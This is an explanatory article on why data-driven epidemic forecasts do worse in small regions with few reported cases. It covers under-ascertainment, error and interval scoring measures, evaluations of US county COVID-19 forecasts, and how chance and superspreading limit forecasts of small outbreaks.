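# Why data-driven epidemic forecasts are worse where few cases are reported, and what asymptomatic infection adds

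## From infections to reported cases to a forecast

An epidemic forecast is a prediction of how much disease a place will see, usually over the next one to four weeks. Hospitals use forecasts to plan staffing and supplies, and health departments use them to time public measures. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has run influenza forecasting challenges since 2013 (CDC, *Behind the Model*), and the COVID-19 pandemic greatly expanded this work. *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset* (Cramer, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes a joint project of the CDC and a university laboratory that had collected forecasts from 110 models by May 2022.

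Those forecasts were better for some places than for others. Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, evaluated 9.7 million forecasts of weekly case numbers. Relative to a simple baseline forecast, most teams did better for the nation and the states than for counties, and better for large counties than for small ones. Small places report few cases, which might make forecasts worse for several reasons. Telling these reasons apart requires a clear definition of a case count.

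### How an infection becomes a reported case

The number of infections includes everyone who carries a pathogen, whether or not anyone knows it. A reported case is an infection that a test or a doctor detected and that then entered the official count. Epidemiologists often draw the steps from infection to reported case as a pyramid, with all infections at the base, reported cases at the tip, and fewer people at each level up.

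Desta, Ota and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating the Under-ascertainment of COVID-19 cases in Toronto, Ontario*, quantified each level for the first wave, March to May 2020, when Toronto still rationed laboratory tests. Applying their average estimates to 1,000 infections gives the following.

| Step | Share who pass it | Left of 1,000 infections |
|---|---|---|
| Develops symptoms | 83.4% | 834 |
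| Meets the criteria for a test | 43.4% | 362 |
| Seeks care | 36.5% | 132 |
| Gets a test | 69.5% | 92 |
| Test detects the virus | 79.4% | 73 |
| Result reaches the city's health department | 79.8% | 58 |

That is about 17 infections for every reported case. Desta and colleagues let each share vary within its uncertainty and estimate 18, with a plausible range of 12 to 29. Some of the inputs are uncertain. In their own survey, only about 17% of the people who sought care got a test. They thought this was implausibly low, so they used it as the minimum and took 75%, from a study of pandemic influenza, as the most likely value. If the survey figure were right, each reported case would represent about 70 infections. The share of infected people with symptoms is also doubtful, because it comes from reported cases, and people who were ill were more likely to be tested at the time.

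The ascertainment fraction, written ρ (rho), is the share of infections in a given place and period that become reported cases. In Toronto that spring, ρ was roughly 0.06. A ρ below 1 is generally called under-ascertainment, whatever the cause, which includes people who never feel ill, people who feel ill but stay at home, and people whose test result is lost. Usage varies, though. *Measuring underreporting and under-ascertainment in infectious disease datasets* (Gibbons, Mangen and colleagues, 2014) uses the term only for infected people who never seek care, and calls later losses underreporting.

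The value of ρ depends on testing and access to health care, not on the disease alone. As Toronto widened its testing criteria over those three months, the estimated number of symptomatic infections per reported case fell from 23 to 17 and then to 12. Gibbons and colleagues add that people in remote communities may have no health service within reach, and that patients and doctors become more alert during an outbreak, so ρ can differ between neighbouring districts and rise in the middle of an epidemic. In *Reconstructing the course of the COVID-19 epidemic over 2020*, Chitwood, Russi and colleagues (2022) used reported cases and deaths to estimate that 22.4% of US infections in 2020 were reported. In the typical state the figure was 13.2% from March to May, and nationally it ranged from 24% to 35% from September onwards. These estimates depend on an assumed risk of death per infection. A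 higher assumed risk implies fewer infections and so a larger ρ.

Official case counts later tracked infections less closely. *Tracking COVID-19 Infections Using Survey Data on Rapid At-Home Tests* compared official US counts with infections that people reported in a large repeated survey. The correlation was 0.96 up to January 2022. Then the federal government distributed home tests in bulk, and over the following year the correlation dropped to 0.55.

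Reported cases also lag behind infections because symptoms take days to appear, people wait before they see a doctor, and laboratories and health departments add further delays.

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of people whom one infected person infects. Infections increase when R is above 1 and decrease when it is below 1. Chitwood and colleagues estimate that on the day each US state reported its first COVID-19 case, R ranged from 1.7 in Washington to 5.9 in New York, with a median of 3.4, and that from May 2020 to the end of the year it stayed between 0.7 and 1.5 in every state. R describes infections and can't be observed directly, so estimating it from reported cases requires assumptions about ρ and the delays.

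### A city and a county

If one resident in a thousand catches the infection each week, a city of 1,000,000 people has about 1,000 new infections a week and a county of 5,000 has about 5. If ρ is 0.2 in both places, close to the US figure for 2020, the city reports about 200 cases a week and the county about 1.

The city and the county have the same rate, 20 reported cases per 100,000 people a week. One established standard classed COVID-19 transmission below that rate as low. Eight weeks of counts in the city might be 207, 191, 214, 186, 202, 195, 221 and 198, while in the county they might be 1, 0, 0, 2, 1, 0, 3 and 1. Both series are invented, but they are typical of the random variation we would see if people were infected and reported independently of one another. Under that assumption, the city's count would fall between about 172 and 228 in 95% of weeks, and the county would report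 no cases in 37% of weeks. Counts in real outbreaks vary more than this because infections and reports tend to cluster.

A zero in the county's record is therefore weak evidence about infection there. If exactly five people catch the disease and each has a one-in-five chance of being counted, the chance that none is counted is 0.8⁵, or about one in three. If infections doubled in both places, the city's count would rise to around 400, a clear increase. The county's average would rise from 1 to 2, a change well within the usual random variation in its counts.

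Series full of zeros are common. *EpiCastBench* (Panja, Li and colleagues, 2026) assembles 40 public collections of epidemic data for testing forecasting models. In one, which contains weekly Zika counts from Mexico between 2015 and 2018, three quarters of the entries are zero.

### What a model does with the counts

There are two broad ways to turn such a series into a forecast. The first, a compartmental model, starts from assumptions about transmission. The simplest version divides a population of N people into S who are susceptible, I who are infectious and the rest, who have recovered, and moves people between these groups by fixed rules. Each day βSI/N people become infected, where β measures how readily the disease spreads between people, and γI people recover, where 1/γ is the average infectious period in days. When nearly everyone is still susceptible, R equals β/γ. The forecaster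 fits β to recent data, then runs the equations forward.

Such a model has few unknowns, which is attractive when data are limited. *A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models* (Rama, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied a more elaborate version, with 16 age groups, to London's first COVID-19 wave. The researchers took the latent period (3.7 days) and the infectious period (2.5 days) from earlier research and estimated only two numbers from the weekly death counts: R at the start of the epidemic and the delay in reporting deaths. However, such a model depends on its assumptions being correct. They deliberately left out interventions and changes in people's movements, and both forecasting methods they built on these equations did worse than a simple benchmark with no epidemiology.

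A data-driven model learns from past data instead of assuming how infection spreads. *Machine Learning for Infectious Disease Risk Prediction* (Liu, Liu and Liu, 2025) surveys such models, from regressions on earlier counts to neural networks that treat regions as nodes in a graph. *Machine learning for data-centric epidemic forecasting* (Rodríguez, Kamarthi and colleagues, 2024) treats hybrid models as a separate category. In a hybrid, a neural network might, for instance, learn from simulated epidemics or under constraints from transmission equations.

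The training routine is much the same across the family, and Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2026), in *SpatialEpiBench*, a benchmark of regional forecasting methods, set out a plain version of it. The model takes the last 12 counts from each region, a stretch known as the lookback or training window, and produces a number for a later week, say four weeks on. During training that later week already lies in the past. The routine can therefore compare the model's number with the count that the authorities actually reported, and adjust the model's internal parameters so that the error shrinks. It does this over all the stretches of history available. Writing xₜ for the count in week t, the aim is a function f for which

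f(xₜ₋₁₁, …, xₜ) ≈ xₜ₊₄

with as small an average error as possible. For weekly data, Lyu and colleagues repeat the whole procedure from scratch every eight weeks, using the latest 100 observations and setting aside the most recent fifth of them to choose between versions of the model. Window lengths are a matter of choice; Panja and colleagues use 24 observations to predict the next 12.

For a single place, a hundred weekly counts (nearly two years of surveillance) give this routine only 85 complete examples of a 12-week window followed by the count four weeks later, and most of them overlap. The county's examples consist largely of zeros and ones.

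### What a forecast consists of, and what it is a forecast of

The forecast horizon is the time between the last available data and the week being forecast. A "one week ahead" forecast submitted to the US Hub by Monday, 12 October 2020 was for the week ending Saturday, 17 October. Accuracy falls as the horizon lengthens, and Lopez and colleagues found that every measure of forecast quality they examined was worse at four weeks than at one.

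A serious forecast also includes a prediction interval, a range that should contain the eventual figure with a stated frequency. In mid-October 2026, CDC's *COVID-19 Ensemble Forecasts* (2026) gave about 3,600 new US hospital admissions for the week ending 24 October, with a 95% interval of 2,500 to 5,800. A month later, CDC's *Forecasts of Flu Hospital Admissions* (2026) gave a much wider range, 8,300 to 34,400, for the last week of November, when the season was only beginning. A wide interval is appropriate if the uncertainty is real, but one that is too narrow misleads hospitals. During the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, the 95% intervals for US case forecasts contained the reported figure less than half the time, and the CDC stopped publishing those forecasts in December 2021.

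Even someone who knew the true infection rate and the true ρ could not give a more precise forecast for the county than "about 1, probably between 0 and 3".

All of these forecasts predict recorded events. The case forecasts that Lopez and colleagues evaluated predicted the number of cases that authorities would report in a given week, by date of report, and the evaluation compared them with that number. The CDC's present targets, hospital admissions and the share of emergency visits due to COVID-19, are also records. The CDC favours admissions over deaths partly because deaths are often too few to forecast from. So if the city reports 200 cases next week, a forecast of 200 is perfect even if 1,000 people caught the disease. The 800 missing infections do not count as error. They can harm the forecast only indirectly, by degrading the counts the model learns from or by changing future counts.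 Forecasting infections would be harder, and missed infections would affect it directly.

Suppose the same data-driven model forecasts next month's reported cases for the city and the county, with the same disease, infection rate and ρ in both. If the county's forecasts are worse, how much of the difference comes from each possible cause? One is chance, since five infections a week can easily become two or nine for no reason that any model could learn. The county's history may also contain too few informative weeks for a model to learn how an outbreak grows. Missed infections may contribute because they reduce a small number to a very small one, and they would do more damage if ρ drifted or differed between the two places. Finally, part of the difference may come from the scoring, because an error of one case is 100% of the county's usual count and 0.5% of the city's.

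Lopez and colleagues still found a clear association between population and forecast skill after adjusting their scores for the size of the counts. They said the association was likely due to chance.

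## Measuring forecast error, and how much worse small regions fare

Lopez and colleagues adjusted for the size of the counts by dividing each model's score by the score of a baseline forecast. Other researchers divide the error by the number of cases, the population or the number of hospital beds, and some don't adjust it. Depending on the measure, the same forecasts can look better or worse in small places than in large ones.

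### The error of a single number

Suppose that in the middle of a wave, a model forecasts 9,500 cases for the same city of 1,000,000 people and 6 for the same county of 5,000. The city then reports 10,000 cases and the county reports 10.

| Measure | City | County | Worse in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute error | 500 cases | 4 cases | City |
| Relative error | 5% | 40% | County |
| Error per 100,000 people | 50 | 80 | County |
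| Error on a log scale | 0.05 | 0.51 | County |

Absolute error is the distance between the forecast ŷ and the observed count y, written |ŷ − y|. It matters most to someone who has to supply tests or beds to both places, because 500 unexpected patients are a bigger problem than 4. It is a poor measure of skill, because a model that forecast no cases for the county would be wrong by only 10, a fiftieth of the error in the city.

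Relative error, |ŷ − y|/y, adjusts for the size of the count but works badly when counts are small. It is undefined when the observed count is zero, which would happen in more than a third of the county's ordinary weeks. It also rewards forecasts that are too low. Suppose the county is equally likely to report 5, 10 or 15 cases. The sensible forecast, 10, has an average relative error of 44%. A forecast of 5 averages only 39%, because its errors come in the weeks with higher counts and so are divided by larger numbers. A score is proper if forecasters can't expect to improve it by reporting something other than what they believe. *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2023) warns that dividing by the count observed later can make a score improper.

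Error per head divides by the population, so it can be calculated even when a region reports no cases. However, it depends on the amount of disease as well as the quality of the forecast. In the example, the city has five times the county's case rate. At the city's rate, the county would report 50 cases, and a forecast that was still 40% too low would have an error of 400 per 100,000 people instead of 80.

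Bosse and colleagues recommend that evaluators also score forecasts on a log scale, where the error is |ln ŷ − ln y|. For small misses this is almost the same as relative error, as the city's figures show. Unlike relative error, it is the same whether a forecast is half the true count or double it. The log error also measures how well a model predicted growth. If cases grow at a rate r from a starting count y₀, they reach y₀ × exp(rt) after time t, and a forecast that assumes a rate r̂ gives y₀ × exp(r̂t). The two logarithms differ by t × |r̂ − r|, which doesn't depend on the starting count. If the forecasts in the example were for two weeks ahead, the model misjudged the weekly growth rate by about 0.03 in the city and 0.26 in the county.

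Zero has no logarithm, so evaluators usually add a small number, often 1, to every forecast and every count. The choice of number can change the error greatly. If the county's forecast is 1 and it reports 0, adding 1 gives an error of 0.69, about the same as forecasting 200 cases for a city that reports 400. Adding 0.001 instead gives an error of 6.9. Bosse and colleagues tried several values on real forecasts for European countries. With 0.001, the smallest countries had the largest errors, and with a very large number the ordering was much the same as for absolute error. They chose 1, and suggest about 10 where forecasts put a lot of probability on zero.

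### Scoring a range of outcomes

A score should also account for a forecast's prediction intervals. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2020) explains how to do this with the weighted interval score (WIS). The COVID-19 forecast hubs in the US and Europe used the WIS, and it is now the de facto standard according to *EpiFlow* (2026), a paper on wastewater forecasting.

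The WIS starts from a score for a single interval. Let the interval run from l to u, and let α be the probability that the outcome falls outside it, so that α is 0.2 for an 80% interval. Then

interval score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from y to the interval, if y is outside it)

The first part penalises width and the second penalises misses. The WIS combines the scores of K intervals with the error of the median forecast m:

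WIS = [½|y − m| + Σ (αₖ/2) × interval scoreₖ] / (K + ½)

The US hub collected 50%, 80% and 95% intervals for each case forecast, but this example uses only the 80% interval. Suppose it runs from 3 to 9 around the county's median forecast of 6. The observed count of 10 is one case above the interval, so the interval score is 6 + 10 × 1 = 16, and the WIS is (2 + 1.6)/1.5 = 2.4. An interval of 2 to 11 would have contained the outcome and reduced the WIS to 1.9. An interval of 0 to 30 would also have contained it, but the extra width would have raised the WIS to 3.3.

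For the city, a median of 9,500 with an interval of 8,800 to 10,200 gives a WIS of 260. The city's score is more than 100 times the county's, even though the city's interval contained the outcome and the county's did not. The WIS is in units of cases, so it depends on the size of the counts much as absolute error does. If every interval shrinks to a single number, the WIS equals the absolute error.

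Bosse and colleagues measured that dependence in forecasts for 32 European countries made between March 2021 and December 2022. For cases two weeks ahead, the WIS was roughly proportional to the forecast count raised to the power 0.88. When the count was ten times as high, the WIS was therefore about 7.5 times as high, which made it about a quarter lower as a share of the count. On a log scale, forecasts of 10 cases scored about twice as badly as forecasts of 100,000. On a square-root scale, which adjusts less strongly for size, forecasts of 100,000 scored worse by a factor of more than ten. The low counts include quiet weeks in large countries, so these results are better evidence about low counts than about small regions.

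Researchers disagree about which scale to prefer. Bracher and colleagues have argued that a score should give most weight to places and weeks with many cases, because public health has most at stake there. Bosse and colleagues reply that such a score gives little weight to a model's failure to predict a rise while numbers are still low. The second argument seems stronger for comparing large and small places, because small places have almost no effect on an average of absolute errors.

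### Dividing by a baseline's score

Another way to allow for size is to compare each model with a simple rule in the same place. The US hub's baseline takes last week's count as its median forecast for each of the next four weeks, and sets the width of its intervals from past changes. Teams did not all submit forecasts for the same weeks and places, so evaluators compare models in pairs. For each pair, they average each model's WIS over the forecasts the two share and take the ratio. A model's relative WIS is the geometric mean of all its ratios, divided by the same figure for the baseline. A value below 1 means the model did better than the baseline.

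The ratio has no units, so it is convenient for comparing a city with a county, but it depends on the baseline's performance as much as on the model's. Suppose the city reported 8,000 cases last week and the baseline's 80% interval is 6,500 to 9,500. When the city reports 10,000, the baseline's WIS is 1,200, and the model's ratio is 260/1,200, or about 0.2. Now suppose the county reported 7 cases last week, with a baseline interval of 3 to 11. The baseline's WIS is 1.5 and the model's ratio is 1.6, so the model did worse than the baseline. If the county had instead reported 3 cases last week, with an interval of 0 to 7, the baseline's WIS would be 4.8 and the model's ratio would be 0.5, better than the baseline, even though the model's forecast and the outcome are the same. Averaging over many weeks removes most of this chance variation, but not systematic differences in how well the baseline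 does.

The ratio compares a model's error with that of a baseline that repeats last week's count. If a place's counts vary at random around a constant level, even a forecaster who knew that level exactly could only get the ratio down to about 0.7 against a baseline with well-chosen intervals. In a city where cases are clearly rising, the baseline misses the whole rise, and a good model can do much better than 0.7. The best achievable ratio may therefore be higher in small places, so a ratio of 0.7 in a county and 0.4 in a city would not prove that the model forecast less skilfully in the county. A ratio above 1 is stronger evidence of a poor model, because repeating last week's count would have been more accurate.

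The baseline also varies. *EpiFlow* reports relative WIS against an ARIMA model, a standard regression of a series on its own past values, so its ratios cannot be compared with those of the US hub.

### Studies in which small places look better

*The forecast of COVID-19 spread risk at the county level* (Hssayeni, Chala and colleagues, 2021) shows that whether forecasts look worse in counties with fewer cases can depend on the measure used. The researchers trained a neural network on case counts, demographic data and Apple Maps driving data to forecast each county's total cases over the next two weeks, and tested it on 531 US counties from August 2020 to January 2021. Absolute error was higher in counties with more cases. But the correlation between forecasts and counts, which shows whether the two rise and fall together, was about 0.8 for most counties and lower in those with fewer than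 2,000 cases over the test period.

Hssayeni and colleagues concluded that the number of cases did not affect the model's performance. This fairly describes the correlations in counties with more than 2,000 cases, but not the absolute errors or the results for counties with fewer cases. The study also provides little evidence about very small places, because it excluded every county with fewer than 150 people per square mile.

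The same effect appears over time. Average absolute error was 146 cases in the validation data, which ended in July 2020, and 605 in the test period, yet the correlation rose slightly, from 0.79 to 0.83. Hssayeni and colleagues attribute the larger errors to the much higher case numbers that winter, especially after 1 December. They make a similar point about a rival county model that had a lower average error but covered all US counties. Sparsely populated counties have few cases and small absolute errors, so including them lowers the average.

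Correlation has its own weakness because it ignores whether forecasts are consistently too high or too low. A model that always forecast half the true count would have a perfect correlation of 1.

Comparing diseases makes small counts look even easier to forecast. In *A Comparison of Infectious Disease Forecasting Methods across Locations, Diseases, and Time*, Dixon, Keshavamurthy and colleagues (2022) forecast monthly cases of typhoid, Q fever and campylobacteriosis, a common bacterial gut infection, in regions of Australia, Israel and the United States. They trained statistical models, decision-tree methods and neural networks on data from 2009 to 2017 and tested them on the first eight months of 2018. Monthly campylobacteriosis counts reached 7,742 in Queensland, while no region had more than 19 typhoid cases in a month. Depending on the model and the measure, average errors were between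 20 and 78 for campylobacteriosis and between 0.2 and 0.8 for typhoid.

Every model scored better in the 20 regions with the fewest cases than in the 20 with the most, but all three measures that Dixon and colleagues used grow with the size of the counts. Two, mean absolute error and root mean square error, are in units of cases. The third, Poisson deviance, is designed for counts, but it is also ten times as large when forecast and outcome are both ten times as large. In the example of the city and the county, the deviance is about 26 for the city and 2 for the county.

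Some forecasts for the low-count regions were very easy. For typhoid and Q fever, all models but one correctly forecast zero cases there. These perfect scores reflect only the absence of the disease, and a health department would want to know when it might arrive. For campylobacteriosis, by contrast, every model forecast cases in at least 15 of the 20 lowest-count regions, although none occurred there. The errors were small in absolute terms, so these regions still counted as the better forecast ones.

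### US county forecasts in 2020 and 2021

The evaluation by Lopez and colleagues is the largest test of the question, and about 97% of its 9.7 million forecasts were for counties. The researchers expected absolute scores to favour small counties, which reported few cases or none, so they divided the counties into five equal groups by population to keep this from distorting the averages. Counties in the bottom group had fewer than about 8,900 residents, and those in the top group had more than 93,230. The county of 5,000 and the city of the running example fall in the bottom and top groups, respectively.

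Most teams did better in larger places, as measured by relative WIS in the 11 sets of forecasts that covered all five groups, the states and the nation. More teams also beat the baseline in their national forecasts (11 of 22) than in their forecasts for states and territories (seven of 22).

This is good evidence that most models improved less on the simple rule in small places, but weaker evidence about why, because the best achievable ratio may itself be higher where counts are small. Lopez and colleagues fitted a regression that adjusted directly for the number of reported cases, but only for the states and the District of Columbia. For counties, they adjusted only by comparing models with the baseline. Relative WIS is also calculated from scores averaged over many places and weeks, so the counties and weeks with the most cases have the most influence within each group. The results for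 small counties may therefore reflect how models performed during outbreaks more than during quiet periods.

Three sets of forecasts showed the opposite pattern, with better relative WIS in smaller places, and one showed no clear pattern. The hub's own ensemble, which took the median of all submitted forecasts at each probability level, beat the baseline by about the same amount at every scale. LNQ-ens1, a combination of three machine learning models, did too. Its 95% intervals also contained the reported count at least 90% of the time at every scale, which no other team achieved. In contrast, LANL-GrowthRate beat the baseline for the nation and the states but did worse than it in the smaller counties.

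At least two models, one of them entirely data-driven, beat the baseline in small counties, so low counts do not make good forecasts impossible. LNQ-ens1 was among the models that beat it, but its team submitted forecasts for only about two thirds of the period and stopped in June 2021, before the Delta wave. The team also adjusted the weights of its component models by hand each week, and its public description is too brief to show which part of the method helped.

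Some earlier work on other diseases found the reverse pattern, with better forecasts at smaller scales. Lopez and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Reis and colleagues of respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), a common cause of lung infections in infants, as an example. Lopez and colleagues suggest that local transmission predicts a place's future better than transmission averaged over a wider area. A national curve can combine outbreaks that start at different times, which may make it harder to extrapolate than the curve of a single outbreak. However, the RSV study compared the nation, regions and states, and even a small state has many times the population of a small county. Forecasts could well improve from the nation to the state level and then worsen at the county level.

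### Errors per head and per hospital bed

In *Auditing the Fairness of the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub's Case Prediction Models*, Abrar, Awasthi and colleagues (2024) examined whether errors in the same hub's county forecasts were larger for some communities than for others. They used forecasts from 36 models for 3,067 counties, from July 2020 to October 2022. They measured error as the pinball loss (half the WIS when both use the same set of forecast values) divided by the county's population, which gives a form of error per head.

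A regression compared counties in large metropolitan areas with those in small and medium metropolitan areas and those outside metropolitan areas. It adjusted for state, residents' health and age, model type, forecast horizon and phase of the pandemic. Relative to counties in large metropolitan areas, the coefficient was 1.027 for those in small and medium metropolitan areas and 1.065 for non-metropolitan counties.

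Abrar and colleagues describe these as errors 2.7% and 6.5% higher. But they took the square root of the loss before fitting the regression, to limit the influence of extreme values. Squaring the coefficients gives a rough estimate of how much higher the loss itself was, about 5% and 13%. The difference was largest at short horizons. For non-metropolitan counties, the coefficient was 1.133 one week ahead, which corresponds to a loss about 28% higher, and 1.020 four weeks ahead, or about 4% higher.

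These gaps are modest compared with the 40% against 5% in the worked example, but they are averages over broad categories, and the adjustments may have absorbed part of the difference. The researchers divided the loss by population but did not include population size in the regression, so the coefficients describe urbanisation. Small population, distance from hospitals and scarcer testing tend to go together. The regression also omits each county's case rate, although error per head increases with the amount of disease. This might help to explain why the gap reversed in two of the seven phases, when non-metropolitan counties had lower errors than large metropolitan ones.

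All these differences are highly statistically significant, but that means little here because the regression treats the 1.5 million forecasts as independent, when many are for the same county in neighbouring weeks or come from similar models.

On the square-root scale, errors in non-metropolitan counties were 9.7% higher for statistical models, 6.6% higher for compartmental models and 4.4% higher for deep learning models. Deep learning had the smallest gap even though it generally needs the most data. Baseline models learn very little from past data, yet their errors per head were also higher in these counties, by 4.9%. This suggests that a good part of the gap does not come from difficulties in training.

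California's health department examined forecasts of a different quantity, the number of people in hospital with COVID-19. In *Assessing the accuracy of California county level COVID-19 hospitalization forecasts*, White, McCorvie and colleagues (2023) evaluated the forecasts on the state's public website from February 2021 to February 2022. They studied four models, an ensemble of the available forecasts and a simple baseline in 55 of the 58 counties. For each forecast, they averaged the absolute error over the following 7, 14 or 21 days and divided the result by the county's usual hospital capacity.

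By this measure, the ensemble's errors were higher and more variable in less populous counties at every forecast horizon. The researchers fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the error. If they used natural logarithms, the slope of the line means that the error was about 16% lower for every additional million residents. Dividing by capacity makes the measure very sensitive to single patients in small counties, since one patient is 4% of capacity in a county with 25 beds.

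Part of the gap arose because fewer teams made forecasts for small counties, so the ensemble there combined fewer models. The model that ranked first in head-to-head comparisons made no forecasts for the rural counties of northern California. White and colleagues evaluated only the central forecasts, because the teams reported their intervals in different formats. A forecast of 3 patients with a realistic range of 0 to 8 would therefore have received no credit for its range. Ranges matter most in small counties, where they expected chance to play a larger part.

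The study's error ratios also broke down in counties with very few beds. Some models had an error of exactly zero there because the number of patients was tiny and the models happened to predict it correctly. Dividing one model's error by another's then gave zero or infinity. The researchers therefore had to exclude seven counties with 25 beds or fewer from their head-to-head comparisons, even though the small-number problem is most severe there.

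### Hospital admissions from 2022 to 2024

More recent results cover influenza as well as COVID-19, but only for states and the nation. In *Forecastability of infectious disease time series*, White and León (2026) examined forecasts of hospital admissions that teams submitted to the US hubs in the winters of 2022–23 and 2023–24. They scored the forecasts on a log scale, after adding 1 to each figure. Errors generally decreased as population increased, both for the ensembles and for most of the individual models they examined.

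They also asked whether some series are harder to forecast whichever model is used. Their measure, forecastability, breaks a series down into regular waves of different lengths. Forecastability is 0% for pure noise, in which all wavelengths are equally strong, and 100% for a single smooth wave. Multiplying all the counts by ten leaves it unchanged, so a large state does not get a high value just because its numbers are large. Even so, more populous states had higher values for both diseases and in both winters.

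For COVID-19 in 2022–23, forecastability was 10% in Idaho and 30% for the United States as a whole. The average log-scale error of the ensemble's central forecast was equivalent to about 25% in Idaho and 21% nationally. The log-scale WIS differed much more, at 26% in Idaho and 14% nationally, so the national forecast's advantage lay mostly in its intervals rather than its central forecast. Some of that advantage may come from the log scale. Bosse and colleagues point out that taking logarithms makes an interval that reaches down to zero look extremely wide, and that intervals reach zero more often when counts are small.

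This study also partly separates the model's performance from the baseline's. In both winters and for both diseases, the ensemble's relative WIS was better where forecastability was higher. When forecastability was 20 percentage points higher, the ratio was 0.10 to 0.23 lower. White and León attribute this to improvement in the ensemble, because the baseline showed no such relationship. Their regressions support this for the baseline's WIS, which had no consistent trend. But the error of the baseline's central forecast, which repeats last week's number, fell significantly with forecastability in three of the four cases, so part of the advantage of more forecastable places is available without any model.

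There are two reasons to be cautious about forecastability as an explanation. White and León calculated it for each whole season afterwards, whereas forecasters have to work with an unfinished season. Its link with population also depends on how often hospitals report. The link was clear in all four cases when they used rolling seven-day totals of daily reports, but it remained significant in only one when they used a single figure per week, which is what the hubs mostly ask teams to forecast.

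White and León then repeated the comparison using the percentage of emergency department visits that were due to each disease. The relationship between population and forecastability was much less consistent, and it was significant only for COVID-19 in the two most recent winters, 2023–24 and 2024–25. If epidemics in large populations were fundamentally more regular, the relationship should also appear in percentages, not only in counts. White and León think it more likely that adding up more people, or more days, makes the signal stronger relative to the noise.

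## Chance in small outbreaks

One infected person may infect nobody, while another may infect ten people. These differences largely cancel out in a large outbreak, which is why case counts are steadier when they cover more people. In a small outbreak, they can determine what happens next.

### The spread of the next generation

The model is a branching process that starts with n infected people. Each person independently infects a random number of others, R on average, who form the next generation and infect others in the same way. The model does not account for the falling number of susceptible people as an epidemic spreads, so it suits outbreaks that are small relative to the population.

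A forecaster also has to decide how much people vary in the number of others they infect. *A beta-Poisson model for infectious disease transmission* (Hilton and Hall, 2024) describes the usual choices. If everyone is equally infectious, the number follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. In many outbreaks, though, a few people infect many others, which is called superspreading. The negative binomial distribution allows for this with a dispersion parameter, k, and has variance R + R²/k, where R is the mean. A small k means large differences between people, and as k grows the distribution approaches the Poisson. Variation beyond the Poisson level is called overdispersion.

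*Estimating the overdispersion in COVID-19 transmission using outbreak sizes outside China* (Endo, Abbott and colleagues, 2020) puts k at about 0.1 for the early pandemic, with a plausible range of 0.05 to 0.2. At that value, about 10% of infected people may cause 80% of new infections. *Superspreading quantified from bursty epidemic trajectories* reports a similar figure, 0.11, from sudden jumps in municipal case counts. For other diseases, *An open-access database of infectious disease transmission trees to explore superspreader epidemiology* uses records of who infected whom. It reports a median k of 0.06 for SARS, 0.24 for MERS (both caused by coronaviruses) and above 1 for norovirus, though these estimates are imprecise.

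The n infected people infect nR others on average. Because they do so independently, their variances add up to n(R + R²/k). Dividing the standard deviation by the mean gives the relative spread of the next generation:

√(n(R + R²/k)) / (nR) = √((1/R + 1/k)/n)

For R = 1.2, the spread is as follows.

| People infected now (n) | No superspreading | k = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41% | 147% |
| 10 | 29% | 104% |
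| 1,000 | 2.9% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 0.9% | 3.3% |

The rows for 5 and 1,000 correspond to the county and the city of the earlier example, if a generation takes about a week.

Even a forecaster who knows R and k exactly can't predict a small outbreak precisely. R and k describe how infectiousness varies among people in general, so the forecaster still can't tell whether a particular person is about to infect 30 others. Suppose ten people are infected, R is 1.2 and k is 0.1. The next generation will average 12 people, but the best possible forecast is a median of 8 with a 95% interval of 0 to 46, and there is a one-in-13 chance that the ten infect nobody. Without superspreading, the interval would be 6 to 19. With 10,000 infected people and the same R and k, it would be about 11,200 to 12,800, which is narrow enough to plan around.

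Statisticians call this kind of uncertainty aleatory, as opposed to epistemic uncertainty, which comes from imperfect knowledge and could be reduced with more data. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) argues that the boundary between the two depends on where the analyst stops refining the model. A contact tracer who learned that one of the ten had just been to a crowded wedding could improve on the forecast above. The calculation therefore gives a minimum error, or noise floor, for forecasts that use only case counts and general facts about the disease.

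The minimum forecast error due to chance rises with the forecast horizon, because each generation of infections adds more randomness. At R = 1.2, the relative spread in case numbers is twice as large after six generations as after one. Six generations take about a month for a disease with a five-day generation time.

Chance matters less in large places, where other errors are bigger. Suppose a model misjudges growth and its forecast is 20% off. Chance produces a spread of that size when about 21 people are infected if there is no superspreading, and when about 270 are if k is 0.1. This makes it plausible that chance explains much of the weaker performance in small counties, as Lopez and colleagues believe. With many thousands infected, the misjudged growth matters far more. In the European forecasts that Bosse and colleagues scored, the WIS increased with the count to the power of 0.88. If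 independent chance events were the only source of error, the power would be 0.5, so most of the error at high counts must have come from something else.

### Outbreaks that die out

Where only one or two people are infected, the outbreak may simply end. In the simplest compartmental model, with infection rate β and recovery rate γ, the next event is a new infection with probability β/(β + γ) = R/(R + 1) and a recovery with probability 1/(R + 1). Let q be the chance that the whole chain of infections starting from one person eventually dies out. A recovery ends the chain. A new infection leaves two infectious people, and both of their chains must die out. So

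q = 1/(R + 1) + [R/(R + 1)] × q²

This equation has two solutions, 1 and 1/R, and when R is above 1 the correct one is 1/R. If I people are infected, all their chains die out with probability (1/R)^I, so the chance of a major outbreak is

1 − (1/R)^I

In the formula, I is the number of people infected, reported or not. Thompson, Gilligan and Cunniffe (2020) explain in *Will an outbreak exceed available resources for control?* that the formula assumes a large susceptible population and independent chains of infection. During the 2014–2016 Ebola epidemic in West Africa, modellers used the formula to estimate the risk of sustained transmission if the virus reached Nigeria.

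At R = 1.2, one infected person starts a major outbreak 17% of the time, two do so 31% of the time and ten 84% of the time. Superspreading makes a major outbreak less likely, because most infected people then infect nobody. *Risk Assessment of Novel Coronavirus COVID-19 Outbreaks Outside China* accounts for this by replacing 1/R with the extinction probability of a negative binomial branching process. With k = 0.1, the chances fall to about 3% for one person, 6% for two and 28% for ten. The simplest model also includes some variation in how many people each person infects, equivalent to k = 1, because those who recover sooner have less time to infect others.

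In a county with a single infection, the outbreak will therefore probably fade away, even though R is above 1. A compartmental model that tracks only averages would forecast growth every time. The average can also be a very unlikely outcome. Thompson and colleagues simulated outbreaks that began with one infected person in a population of 1,000, with R = 2. Almost all of them infected either 1 to 20 people or 700 to 860, although the average was around 400.

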